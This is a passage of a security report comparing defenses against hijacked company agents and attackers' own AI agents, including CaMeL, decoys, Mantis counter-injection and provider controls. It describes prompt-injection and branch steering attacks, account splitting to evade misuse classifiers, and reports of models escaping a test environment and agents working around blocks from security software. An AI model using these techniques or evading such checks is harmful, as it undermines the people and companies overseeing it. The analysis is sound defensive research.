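CaMeL blocks nearly every attack in AgentDojo, but reports of its usefulness vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security (2025)* describes its task performance as "comparable". Tallam and Miller cite a completion rate of 67% from the original work. *SecureClaw (2026)*, a paper on a competing defense, reports its own test of CaMeL on the full benchmark, in which none of 629 attacks succeeded but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The competing defense completed 59.

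The policy checks explain part of the spread. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. It completed 66.7% of them with the checks off and 37.5% with the checks on. There were only 16 tasks, each run three times, so both figures have wide margins of error.

The same tests suggest that most of CaMeL's protection comes from the fixed plan. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool that the plan would never include. Across two models, attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 completed attacked runs with the checks off and in none of 588 with the checks on. By these numbers, the checks stopped fewer than 1% of attacks and halved CaMeL's usefulness.

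That comparison undervalues the checks, though, because the benchmark's attacks were not written to beat CaMeL. An attacker who knew how CaMeL worked would tamper with the data instead of trying to add steps. The checks are meant for cases like this, such as when an attacker changes Bob's address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without policy checks on a set of industrial maintenance tasks and found that it impaired stronger models less. It reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the privileged model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. For example, if the assistant reads in an email that tomorrow's meeting has moved, it can't check the calendar unless the plan already allowed for it.

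Some newer defenses reduce task completion less. In the *AutoDojo* tests, Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most seven points. Progent restricts the agent to tools that suit the user's request, while ROPE accepts a sensitive detail, such as a payment recipient, only if it can trace that detail to the user. Rewritten attacks succeeded against them at most 11% of the time, even on vague requests. Ma and colleagues, who ran the tests, also built ROPE, so other researchers need to check its result. CaMeL was the most effective defense overall but reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

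Someone also has to write and maintain a CaMeL policy for each tool. Tallam and Miller expect large organizations with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. CaMeL also calls two models where an ordinary agent calls one, which adds time and expense.

All these designs trade flexibility for safety. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a paper whose recommended designs "explicitly prevent" agents from solving arbitrary tasks. This restriction may be hard to accept for a company that bought an agent to handle any task.

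### What CaMeL does not cover

CaMeL can't verify that data is true. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to pay the bill in an attached file, and an attacker has replaced the account number. The payment is part of the plan, and the number comes from the file, as the employee asked. A policy can stop this payment only by blocking every payment whose details come from a file. Garby and colleagues built an agent that lets the planner approve such uses of outside data in advance. It completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, twice the rate of CaMeL with checks on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs, and both involved a false payment request in a file.

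A plan can also leave too many choices open to an attacker. When a task told CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the privileged model sometimes wrote a program with a step for every tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose which tools to use. With the policy checks off, this let attacks through.

The problem grows when an agent operates a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to prepare branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice that the agent should close. An attacker can then place a fake cookie notice in an advertisement and lead the agent to a malicious site. In this attack, which the paper calls *branch steering*, the attacker chooses the branch even though every click follows the plan. The adapted version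 kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks (2026)* presents a possible fix, COBRA, which adds limits on what the agent may do on each branch. COBRA stopped every attack in the paper's tests. When the researchers turned off the protection aimed at each attack, 174 of 199 attacks succeeded, so a trusted plan alone was a weak defense in these tests.

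An agent's choices can also leak private data. If an assistant sends a message only when a bank balance exceeds some amount, anyone who receives the message learns something about the balance. CaMeL blocks the simplest version of this leak, but Garby and colleagues found that it misses one in which the balance first changes another value, which then determines whether the message is sent.

Connecting several protected agents creates another gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues used CaMeL to protect three agents, one of which coordinated the other two. The user asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction planted in the applicant database did not affect the database agent or the coordinator, because both treated it as data. But the coordinator then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request, including the planted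 instruction, as coming from its user, and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, and the interpreter enforces the separation. In tests on five models, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time with no CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own, and never with multi-CaMeL. The rate without any CaMeL varied widely between models, from 36.1% against GPT-4.1 to 1.5% against Fable 5 and zero against GPT-5.5. A company using the newest models would see little improvement on these particular attacks, although the researchers caution that GPT-5.5's score doesn't show it could resist attacks that adapt.

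CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, improves on CaMeL by checking the whole plan before any tool runs. CaMeL checks each tool call just before it happens, so an agent can work for an hour before a rule blocks the last step. CaMeLoT can enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before disconnecting a machine. When a plan breaks a rule, it reports the violation to the planner, which can then try again. It trusts the same inputs as CaMeL, including the user's request.

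CaMeL's trust in the user's request is a weakness. The tampered Trivy extension gave its prompt to coding agents directly, as a user would. CaMeL would have treated this prompt as the user's request and planned the theft, and only its policies could have stopped that plan from running.

### Whether these controls hinder an attacker's own agent

Most of these controls restrict the company's agents, so they do little against an outside agent that has no access yet. Several become useful if the outside agent gets in or steals a credential.

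| Control | Does it hinder an outside agent with no access? | What changes once that agent has a foothold or a stolen credential? |
|---|---|---|
| Model resistance | No, because the agent is following its owner's instructions | Nothing |
| Least privilege and short-lived credentials | No | The credential unlocks less and may already have expired |
| Separate agent identities | No | The company can cancel one agent's token without disrupting anyone else |
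| Rule of Two | No | A stolen agent token may come with fewer powers |
| Egress control | No | It can stop a compromised machine from sending data out |
| Human confirmation | No | It helps only if the target system itself requires approval |
| Review of files and plugins | Only if the agent tries to get in through one | It may reveal files the intruder has planted |
| CaMeL | No | Nothing, if the intruder uses the company's systems directly |

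These defenses apply to an outside agent only when it tries to get in by hijacking one of the company's agents, as hackerbot-claw did. It then faces the same defenses as a person who sends a malicious email. JADEPUFFER's agent would have faced none of them because it came in through an unpatched server.

A limit that the mail server enforces applies to both the hijacked mail assistant and an intruder who has the assistant's token. If only the harness stops the assistant from deleting messages, the intruder can connect to the server directly and delete them.

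## Defenses against attackers' own agents

A company can defend against an attacker's agent by blocking its routes into the company's systems and by setting traps that exploit its reliance on a language model. The company can't retrain the agent, restrict its tools or switch it off, but model suppliers can refuse an attacker's requests or close the attacker's account.

### Patching and exposure

Software makers patch most of the flaws they learn about, but many organizations install the patches late or never. An attacker working by hand could easily miss an unpatched flaw, because they had time to try only a few on each target.

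Suppose attackers know 1,000 old flaws and a company has left ten of them unpatched. An attacker with time to try only 20, picked at random, has about an 18% chance of hitting one of the ten. If the company patches nine, the chance drops to 2%. But an agent that tries all 1,000 gets in even if only one flaw remains, so patching the tenth becomes much more valuable.

Real attackers don't pick flaws at random, but JADEPUFFER's agent targeted old ones, including a 2021 flaw in the victim's settings service. Clark concludes that agents make it "effectively free" to try every vulnerability on record.

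Attackers' agents also leave less time to install a patch, so a company that installs patches once a month is too slow. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) cites intrusions in which attackers using ARTEX gained privileged access within hours of first targeting a victim.

Patching quickly is getting harder, though, because defenders use AI to find flaws too. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that major technology providers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in one month. The NCSC's chief technology officer, quoted in The Record, tells organizations to prepare for a "patch wave". Any patch can break something that depends on the old software, so companies like to test patches first. A company that can't keep up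 should first patch the systems that outsiders can reach.

A company can also take services off the public internet so that outsiders can't use those services' flaws to get in. This also protects against undiscovered flaws, which patching can't fix, such as the one OpenAI's models used to get out of their test environment.

The NCSC believes that good practice, which includes these measures, would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. Martin quotes the NCSC's warning that an agent can find "in minutes" a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

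AISI's Zero Energy test is hard to reconcile with this view, since two models took over a well-protected network that had no deliberately planted way in. The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advised organizations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours. That is sensible because the models in the test started with network access, which is harder for an attacker to get when less is exposed.

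### Login checks

Patching doesn't stop an attacker who has a working password. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Martin reports that most got in by basic methods, including reusing exposed credentials.

The usual remedy for stolen passwords is to require a second proof of identity, such as a physical security key. Replacing default passwords also matters, because an agent can try the default for every product it finds. JADEPUFFER's agent got into a storage service with a default password.

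A second proof of identity doesn't protect against a stolen token, because a system issues the token after the login checks. The attackers who stole Drift's tokens never had to log in to the companies' Salesforce accounts. Tokens therefore need short lifetimes and narrow permissions.

A system can also check where a connection comes from. JADEPUFFER's agent connected to the victim's database over the internet with an administrator's credentials. Clark recommends keeping administrator accounts off the internet and restricting the addresses that can reach them. With those limits, the database would have refused the agent's connection even though the password was valid.

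Clark's report also describes an agent that tried to forge a login token for the settings service, using a default signing key that has been public since 2020. The agent abandoned that route when the service's response indicated that it had a custom key. Elsewhere Clark lists an unchanged default key among the weaknesses behind the attack, so it isn't clear how well this protection held. Either way, the agent got in by other routes.

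### Decoys

A decoy is a fake system, file or credential. Security teams call the fake systems honeypots and the fake credentials canaries. Employees have no reason to access a decoy, so anyone who does is probably an intruder.

An agent that searches everything should run into decoys often. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* describes 59 runs of ARTEX in Amazon's cloud. Every run touched a decoy, most within five minutes. Tracebit sells decoys, so it stood to benefit from this result.

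*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from a small experiment. Ghifiardi set up a mock database service that leaked its real key through a debugging page, and he placed decoys elsewhere on the service. In two sessions, an agent running on a small open-weight model found the real key and exported the records in six requests. It never touched a decoy because it already had what it needed.

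He then put a fake key where the real one had leaked, and ran 60 sessions with an even smaller model:

| Setup | Agent exported the records | System cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Real key leaks | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Fake key in place of the leak | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak accounted for all of the prevention, and the decoy added only detection. Detection is still useful because an agent that finds one leak closed will look for another, and the company now knows the agent is there. In a separate test on Google's cloud, a login to a decoy caused the system to refuse the attacker's valid key about 0.3 seconds later. Another client on the same service completed all 100 of its requests.

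The model was weak and Ghifiardi told it where to look, so the experiment provides little evidence about a strong agent that has to explore. Zero successes in 20 sessions is also compatible with a true success rate of up to 16%.

### Moving the attacker to a copy

Ghifiardi could close the leak because he knew about it. Roh and colleagues tested a defense for flaws that the owner doesn't know about:

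1. Before any attack, one AI agent reads the application's source code and predicts where an attacker will strike. Another designs decoys to suit the application, such as fake pages and fake passwords.
2. A router, which is ordinary software, watches each visitor's requests. If a visitor uses a decoy or sends an attack to one of the predicted weak spots, the router treats that visitor as an attacker.
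3. The router sends all the attacker's later requests to an isolated copy of the application, which holds a fake secret.

They tried this on web applications with real, known vulnerabilities, none of which they revealed to the defending agents:

| Attacker | Tasks | Real application compromised, no defense | With decoys and router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, running on a DeepSeek model | The same 40 | 20 | 0 |
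| ARTEX, running on a DeepSeek model | 20 new ones | 15 | 0 |

Nine of the 40 ARTEX tasks had no valid run with the defense on, so the zero in the middle row is based on 31 runs. Preparing the decoys typically cost a little over $2 and took 7 to 16 minutes per application.

ARTEX still broke into the copy on 26 of the 60 tasks while the real application stayed intact. The router usually identified ARTEX within about half a minute, after five or six requests. The remaining danger is an attack that succeeds before the router reacts.

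Across tests of this defense and a more elaborate version, ARTEX also reported a planted secret to its operator as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks. In five of those reports, it correctly labelled another item as a decoy. A criminal would have to check such findings by hand, so using an agent would save them less.

Roh and colleagues didn't test blocking the attackers that the router identified, which might have protected the real application just as well. Each attacker in the test also had its own connection, so the router never had to work out which requests came from the same attacker. An attacker on the open internet can switch to a new address and start again as an unknown visitor.

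Decoys are less reliable when the attacking agent can still reach the real target. *AgentTrap* (2026) places a decoy next to a vulnerable page and adapts its answers to what the agent does. Roh and colleagues report that it reduced attackers' success rate only from 95.8% to 79.2%. *AgentSnare* (2026) argues that fixed decoys become less effective as a capable agent keeps exploring, so it builds new ones during the attack. Roh and colleagues report that it prevented every real break-in on 15 tasks. Their own decoys were fixed and still worked, probably because the router didn't let the agent return to the real application.

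### Prompt injection against the attacker

An attacker's agent reads whatever the target sends back, so a defender can plant instructions for it in those responses. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes the best-known early attempt, a system called Mantis that uses decoys and prompt injection.

Mantis offers the agent an easy target, such as a file server that accepts anonymous logins. Once the agent breaks in, Mantis adds instructions to the server's reply, hidden from anyone looking at the screen. Because Mantis waits for the break-in, innocent visitors are less likely to receive them. The instructions fit what the agent is already trying to do, which worked better than telling it to ignore its orders.

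One version of Mantis stalls the agent in an endless tree of fake folders with promising names. Each folder listing can contain thousands of entries, and the attacker pays the model's provider to process them all. In the tests, no agent left the tree after entering it. The other version tricks the agent into giving the defender control of the machine the agent runs on.

Pasquini and colleagues tested three attacking agents, mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against three very easy practice machines. The agents succeeded in 60% to 100% of attempts without Mantis and in less than 3% with it. Mantis stalled or counterattacked them about 95% of the time.

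Those models are now old. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers increasingly train models to resist planted instructions. This training protects companies' agents from hijacking, but it also makes attackers' agents harder to divert, and an attacker can pick whichever model resists best.

Attackers' agents in 2026 still act on what they read. Clark reports that JADEPUFFER's agent responded to planted text in sessions weeks apart, but he doesn't describe the text or the response. His observation is good evidence that planted text can reveal a language model at work, but not that it can turn the agent against its operator.

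*Say Shibboleth* identifies an agent's model and harness without giving the agent instructions. It sets up fake services that require something from the agent before releasing what it wants. For example, a service might ask for a written explanation of a change before it hands over a password. Models write such explanations differently, so the text helps to identify the model. The method picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time, and the right harness out of four 92% of the time. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, their writing still gave useful clues.

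Knowing the model would tell a victim such as Hugging Face which provider to contact.

Attackers can also adapt to decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attacking agent that correctly identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt listed the telltale signs of a honeypot, and 19% of the time without the list. A company that uses a standard honeypot should expect some agents to recognize it. An agent that avoids everything suspicious may also skip some real systems, which would help the defender.

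### The problem with counterattacks

A defender can take over the attacker's machine without prompt injection. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) describes seven decoys from the security firm NebuSec that ran the firm's code inside ARTEX's container, the closed-off environment where the agent works. Six succeeded in 33 of 36 laboratory runs, and the seventh succeeded in all eight of its runs.

Counterattacks are risky because the machine running the agent may not belong to the attacker. The amateur in the OALABS logs ran his agents on someone else's server, so a counterattack would have hit another victim. When Pasquini and colleagues introduced Mantis, they raised ethical and legal concerns about "hacking back". They also pointed out that a careful attacker can run the agent in a sandbox, where a counterattack achieves little. Stalling an agent avoids these problems because everything happens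 on the defender's own systems.

### Comments in the attacker's code

The comments that helped Sysdig recognize a model behind JADEPUFFER can also reveal an attacker's aims. Some showed which databases the agent considered most worth destroying. Clark suggests that defenders use such comments to detect attacks and prioritize alerts.

Comments in an attacking agent's code can save an investigator a lot of time, since working out an intruder's aims from commands alone is slow. They are less useful for stopping an attack in progress. JADEPUFFER's comment about the databases was part of the same code that deleted them, so a defender who read it would have had almost no warning.

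Comments can also be wrong. A company that believed JADEPUFFER's unsupported claim of a backup might have paid for data that the attacker didn't have. An attacker can tell the model to leave comments out, so their absence doesn't prove that a person wrote the code.

### When a benign agent takes the bait

Decoys rely on legitimate users never touching them, which is a less safe assumption when some users are AI agents. In one of Ghifiardi's group tests, a legitimate agent already had the correct key in its instructions but still opened the debugging page, chose the fake key it found there, and was cut off. In another test, with a different model, the legitimate agent saw the fake key and didn't use it. Two tests with small models can't show how common the mistake is.

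Sophos saw coding agents try one tool after another when security software blocked them. Even a larger model that behaves this way could well try a password it finds in an old file.

The consequences depend on the defense:

- If a canary only raises an alert, an analyst wastes some time.
- If the system cuts the agent off, its work stops. Ghifiardi's system did this for 15 minutes at a time, which limits the damage from a mistake.
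- If a router moves the agent to a fake copy, the agent may carry on without noticing. A customer's purchasing agent could place an order that never reaches the seller and report that it had succeeded. Roh and colleagues' router never moves a visitor back, and they advise operators to keep a way to release people.
- If the decoy contains planted instructions, the defender may hijack an innocent party's agent, much as Alibaba Cloud's measure against suspected abuse reached an honest developer's.

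In 117 test runs by Roh and colleagues, an automatic visitor that followed links on the real site never ended up on the copy. But it didn't log in, search or upload anything, which a working agent would do.

A company can reduce these errors by giving its agents their own identities, so that an analyst can see at once whose agent used the canary. It shouldn't simply exempt its own agents, though, because one that uses a canary may have made an innocent mistake, or an outsider may have hijacked it and sent it looking for passwords. Canaries are therefore one of the few traps that can catch both hijacked agents and attackers' own agents.

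Companies also run attacking agents to test their own defenses or a client's. Decoys like NebuSec's would run code in those agents' containers too. David advises giving each task a disposable sandbox with limited network access and no secrets in it.

### What model providers can do

An attacker who uses a commercial model depends on the company that runs it. That company can intervene at several points:

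| Measure | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Training teaches the model to decline harmful requests | A false cover story can make an attack look like a legitimate test |
| Misuse classifiers | Separate software looks for signs of an attack in requests and answers | Honest security testers send similar requests |
| Account bans | The provider closes an account and may cancel its keys | The attacker may have other accounts |
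| Customer checks | The provider verifies who a customer is before allowing risky uses | An attacker can steal a verified customer's key |
| Staged access | Trusted users get the most capable or least restricted version first | Other models eventually catch up |

Refusals alone did little against the amateur in the OALABS logs. A classifier can help by assessing a series of requests together rather than one at a time. SecurityBrief US reports that Google disabled accounts behind several campaigns, then used what it had observed to improve its models' safety systems.

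Customer checks are meant to distinguish attackers from defenders, who ask for the same things. A request to test a server for a known flaw may be harmless or criminal, depending on who owns the server. The text of the request can't show which it is, but a verified identity and a contract with the server's owner might.

Staged access, as with Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and the less restricted Mythos 5.2, mainly gives defenders time. If defenders get a capable model first, they can use it to find flaws and write patches before attackers have an equally good model, but this helps only if they also install the patches.

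### How attackers get around providers

Splitting an attack into innocent-looking requests, as GTG-1002 did, makes the attack harder for both the model and a classifier to recognize. Spreading those requests over several accounts makes it harder still. Suppose an attack takes 50 requests and a classifier has a 5% chance of flagging each one. If all 50 come from one account, that account has a 92% chance of being flagged at least once. If the attacker divides them evenly among ten accounts, each account has only a 23% chance. The attacker would lose two or three accounts and keep the rest.

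A provider can respond by linking accounts that share payment details or attack the same target. Resellers make this difficult because a reseller's account may carry requests from many customers, most of them uninvolved in the attack.

Stolen access is a bigger problem for customer checks. SecurityBrief US reports that in one intrusion Google described, the attacker found an exposed GitHub token, entered a company's cloud account and switched on AI services there. The provider would have seen a verified business using a service it was entitled to. Cybersecurity Dive reports that attackers target AI models to steal credentials and take over victims' cloud environments. Companies should therefore protect their AI keys as they protect their other credentials, and Clark advises against keeping them on servers that run AI applications.

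None of these measures affects an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own machine. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. If that gap holds, by about the middle of 2027 anyone will be able to download a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra.

The Australian Signals Directorate, however, warns in iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* that it is "no longer safe" to assume attackers will lag by many months. The agency notes that cheap open-weight models can reproduce many of the vulnerability discoveries that made Claude Mythos notable. Its warning is compatible with Epoch AI's position because Epoch AI compared models, and an attacker with a stolen key can use the best closed model on the day it comes out.

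A less capable model is also good enough for many targets. In Roh and colleagues' tests without a defense, a cheaper setup, ARTEX with a DeepSeek model, compromised 20 of 40 applications, while Claude Opus 4.8 compromised 26. The tests differed in too many ways to rank the two models. The lag protects a company more if it has already patched its known flaws, because breaking into it then takes a better model.

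### Why providers can do little about hijacking

When an outsider hijacks a company's agent, the account belongs to a genuine customer and nearly all its requests are legitimate, so customer checks reveal no problem. Banning the account would punish the victim and stop the agent's useful work, while the attacker, who has no account, could move on to another company.

Refusals don't prevent hijacking either, because forwarding an email or paying an invoice is ordinary work, not a kind of request that a model can refuse as harmful. The action is harmful only because the user didn't ask for it. A misuse classifier built to detect hacking usually won't flag the text.

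Staged access can make hijacking more dangerous. A trusted customer may have a version of the model that refuses less, and an attacker who hijacks that customer's agent can use that version without passing any checks.

Unlike its customers, a provider sees requests from many companies. If the same planted text appears in hundreds of companies' requests, as it might when malware such as the tampered Trivy extension spreads, the provider could recognize a campaign that each victim would see as a single odd event. The provider can also train its models to resist prompt injection, which helps against hijacking far more than any ban.

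### Which controls help against which threat

In the table, "strong" means a control can prevent most attacks of that type or most of the resulting harm, and "partial" means it works only in some cases or at some stages. The ratings are judgments, because nobody has compared all these controls in tests.

No control is strong against both threats. Least privilege comes closest, because it limits what a credential can do no matter who uses it. Separate identities, egress control, human confirmation, file reviews and decoys each partly help against both. A company with a small budget could reasonably start with least privilege and patching, which together cover a good part of each threat.

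| Control | Against a hijacked agent | Against an attacker's own agent |
|---|---|---|
| Training and filters against prompt injection | Partial: some reworded attacks still succeed | No help: the agent is following its owner's orders |
| Least privilege and short-lived credentials | Strong: the agent can't misuse access it doesn't have | Partial: they limit what a stolen credential unlocks |
| Separate agent identities | Partial: they allow tighter limits, but someone has to set them | Partial: the company can cancel one stolen token without disrupting other users |
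| Rule of Two | Strong: an unsupervised agent lacks one of the properties a serious attack needs | No help: the attacker decides what the agent can do |
| Egress control | Partial: it can stop theft but not deletion | Partial: it can stop data from leaving after a break-in |
| Human confirmation | Partial: people approve plausible requests | Partial: it works only if the target system itself requires approval |
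| Review of instruction files, plugins and memory | Partial: it misses instructions in new emails and web pages | Partial: it closes only one way in |
| CaMeL | Strong: planted text can't add steps to a fixed plan | No help: the intruder doesn't use the company's planner |
| Prompt patching and fewer exposed services | No help: planted text arrives through channels the agent needs | Strong: they remove the flaws and services that agents search for |
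| Strong login checks | No help: the agent is already logged in | Strong: a stolen password isn't enough, although a stolen token may be |
| Decoys and canary credentials | Partial: they catch an agent only if it goes looking for secrets | Partial: they detect or divert an agent only if it touches them |
| Planted instructions that stall an intruder | No help: the company would be injecting its own agent | Partial: newer models resist them better |
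| Providers' refusals, bans and customer checks | No help: the account and most of the requests are legitimate | Partial: stolen keys and open-weight models get around them |

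## Which risk is larger

A company that can't pay for every control has to decide which threat to address first. Official assessments don't help much, because they tend to name both threats without ranking them. In its May 2025 forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" make intrusions more effective and that AI systems "almost certainly" give attackers more to attack. *Five Eyes on AIs*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's commentary on a warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, also covers both threats.

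Other sources emphasize one of the two risks. *6 Predictions for the AI Economy*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks, predicts that in 2026 attackers will make companies' agents their main target instead of people. One good prompt injection would give them "an autonomous insider at their command". Palo Alto Networks sells protection for agents, so it benefits if customers believe this. The NCSC's warnings in late 2026, by contrast, emphasized attackers' own agents. Martin reports that its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents because attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a huge scale.

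Neither Palo Alto Networks nor Horne compared the two threats directly, so the full case for each side has to draw on several sources.

### The case that hijacking is worse

This argument has three premises: the attacker starts with access, the hijacked agent looks legitimate, and one flaw can affect every copy of the agent.

The first premise describes many current agents well. ISACA calls inherited access one of the biggest risks with agents, because they often have the same permissions as the employee using them. Some also run in "YOLO mode", a setting that skips requests for permission. But the company granted that access and can reduce it. Cisco Talos' *Agentic AI security* sets the goal of ensuring that a compromised agent exposes no more than a compromised user would. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, passes on the stricter rule that a model's privileges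 should drop to the level of the person whose information it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have only a stranger's access, so hijacking it would achieve very little.

The second premise is also true for now, since the NCSC finds current attack frameworks noisy and a hijacked agent acts from an account the company trusts. However, David C points out that a hijacker will probably have to refine the attack, and that failed tool calls could reveal the early attempts. The company could then stop the attack before it works, but only if someone is watching the logs. The logs won't show those attempts if the attacker practices on a private copy of the agent, as Khan did with Cline's.

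The third premise is the weakest, because ordinary software has shared flaws too. Every unpatched Langflow server had the flaw that JADEPUFFER's agent exploited. An outside agent can scan the internet for such servers, while a hijacker has to get each copy of an agent to read the planted text. Shared flaws add to the danger of hijacking, but they don't make it more dangerous than intrusion.

The argument also assumes that attackers will choose this method. So far, the evidence does not support Palo Alto Networks' prediction. In a press release about its annual study of data breaches, IBM (2026) reports that one in four malicious breaches were AI-enabled, and most of these involved deepfake impersonation or AI-enabled malware. Deepfakes are meant to fool people, so people are still a major target.

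But a low number of attacks today is not very reassuring. Google expects planted instructions to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can use their own agents to cut costs. David C compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack that slips commands into a website's database. SQL injection was first described in the 1990s but peaked around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites and few of those sites had protected themselves. He thinks a similar wave of breaches could follow if companies build AI into most of their software without planning for prompt injection.

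### The case that attackers' own agents are worse

The argument that attackers' own agents are the larger risk has four premises: these agents can use any tools the attacker wants, they keep trying, they threaten organizations that have no agents, and they improve with each new model.

Attackers who run their own agents can choose their tools, which gives them an advantage over a hijacker, who is limited to the tools the company gave its agent. It is less of an advantage over the company itself, because the tools in current frameworks aren't new. The NCSC also expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage", because they can monitor and change their own systems and decide what behavior is acceptable there. But it warns that they need investment and discipline to use it. A company that has neglected its systems for years has lost most of this advantage.

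It is easier to show that attackers' own agents are persistent. According to Martin, the NCSC says the frameworks search exhaustively, learn instantly from failures and run cheaply at scale. Hijackers can be persistent too, and Willison calls a filter that catches 99% of prompt injections "effectively worthless" because an attacker will look for the few that get through. An attacker's own agent still has an advantage because it gets more feedback when an attempt fails.

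The third premise is true, but it is about how many organizations are at risk, not how much risk each one faces. Good security practice also prevents most of these attacks, but many organizations don't follow it. The NCSC forecast a "digital divide" between systems that keep up with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that don't. The victims include large, well-known organizations too, as attackers reportedly used ARTEX to compromise the European Commission in October 2026.

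The fourth premise has the best recent support. In May 2025 the NCSC considered fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. That forecast now looks dated. Two models have since taken over AISI's hardened test network without human help, although they started with network access. After that result, the NCSC wrote that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

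Defenders can use better models too. A British government project called DROMOS tested frontier AI on the government's own networks and, according to Martin, found "hundreds of potential security issues, including critical vulnerabilities". Most organizations are not doing this yet. Of the 602 breached organizations covered in IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), half used AI agents to hunt for or respond to threats, but only 18% used them to find and manage vulnerabilities.

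Better models could raise or lower the risk of hijacking, because they resist planted instructions better but also help attackers write them. They more clearly raise the risk of intrusion, at least for organizations that are slow to use the same models in defense.

### An expected-loss example

Each threat has advantages that the other lacks, so the premises alone can't show which risk is larger. One way to compare them is by *expected loss*, the average number of successful attacks in a year multiplied by the average cost of each. All the inputs in this example are invented.

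Suppose a company has 50 agents, and each reads 2,000 items from outside the company every day. That makes 36.5 million items a year. If one item in a million contains a usable injection, the agents will read 36.5 injections a year. If 1% of those succeed and each success costs $200,000, the expected loss from hijacking is

36.5 × 0.01 × $200,000 = $73,000 a year.

Suppose attackers' own agents also make 400 serious attempts a year to break into the same company. If 0.1% succeed and each success costs $1 million, the expected loss from intrusion is

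400 × 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $400,000 a year.

On these numbers intrusion is more than five times as costly. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Loss from hijacking | Loss from intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $73,000 | $400,000 |
| 10% of injections succeed | $730,000 | $400,000 |
| Tighter permissions for agents cut the loss per hijacking by 80% | $14,600 | $400,000 |
| Patching cuts the success rate of intrusions to 0.01% | $73,000 | $40,000 |

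The inputs are multiplied, so if one estimate is ten times too high, the answer is too. Hijacking becomes the larger risk once about 5.5% of injections succeed. Published tests have produced rates below and above that threshold, such as 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 17.8% for Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface.

### Which inputs have evidence behind them

A company can count its own agents and the items they read. The other inputs are harder to estimate.

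The best evidence for the share of items with a usable injection is the web survey by Khodayari and colleagues, who found planted instructions on about eight in every million pages. Most of the instructions were harmless to a company's agents. Only about 150 pages in the whole collection, or at most one in eight million, had instructions meant to steal data or run destructive commands. The invented rate of one in a million therefore lies between the rate for all planted instructions and the rate for clearly dangerous ones.

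The risk also depends on what an agent reads. The survey found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular sites than on less popular ones, but some kinds of site, such as job listings and shopping, had high rates even when they were popular. An agent that screens job applicants could encounter far more planted text than one that reads major news sites. The survey is little help in estimating the risk from email, because an attacker can send as many messages as they like to one company.

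The invented 1% success rate is plausible. Closed models followed the planted instructions in 0.6% of the survey's summarizing tests.

There is much less evidence about intrusion attempts. Neither the NCSC nor the FBI has published a count, and AISI's tests leave out the initial break-in. Estimates also depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. GTG-1002 broke into a handful of roughly 30 targets, which is more than 10%. At even a 10% rate, 400 attempts a year at one company would mean 40 break-ins. But GTG-1002 spent hours on each target with skilled people in charge, so its attempts aren't comparable to automated probes that give up after a few minutes.

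The most data is available on costs. IBM puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million and of a security incident involving prompt injection at $5.89 million. AI-enabled breaches cost about $6 million on average. If these figures replace the invented costs in the original example, the expected losses are about $2.15 million for hijacking and $2.4 million for intrusion, and the large gap between them almost disappears.

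That calculation probably overstates both losses, especially the loss from hijacking. IBM studied organizations that had already suffered a breach, whereas many successful injections may only spoil a summary. If only one in ten hijackings became a breach and the rest cost nothing, the expected loss from hijacking would be about $215,000. The $6 million figure also fits attackers' own agents poorly, because it is based mostly on deepfakes and malware.

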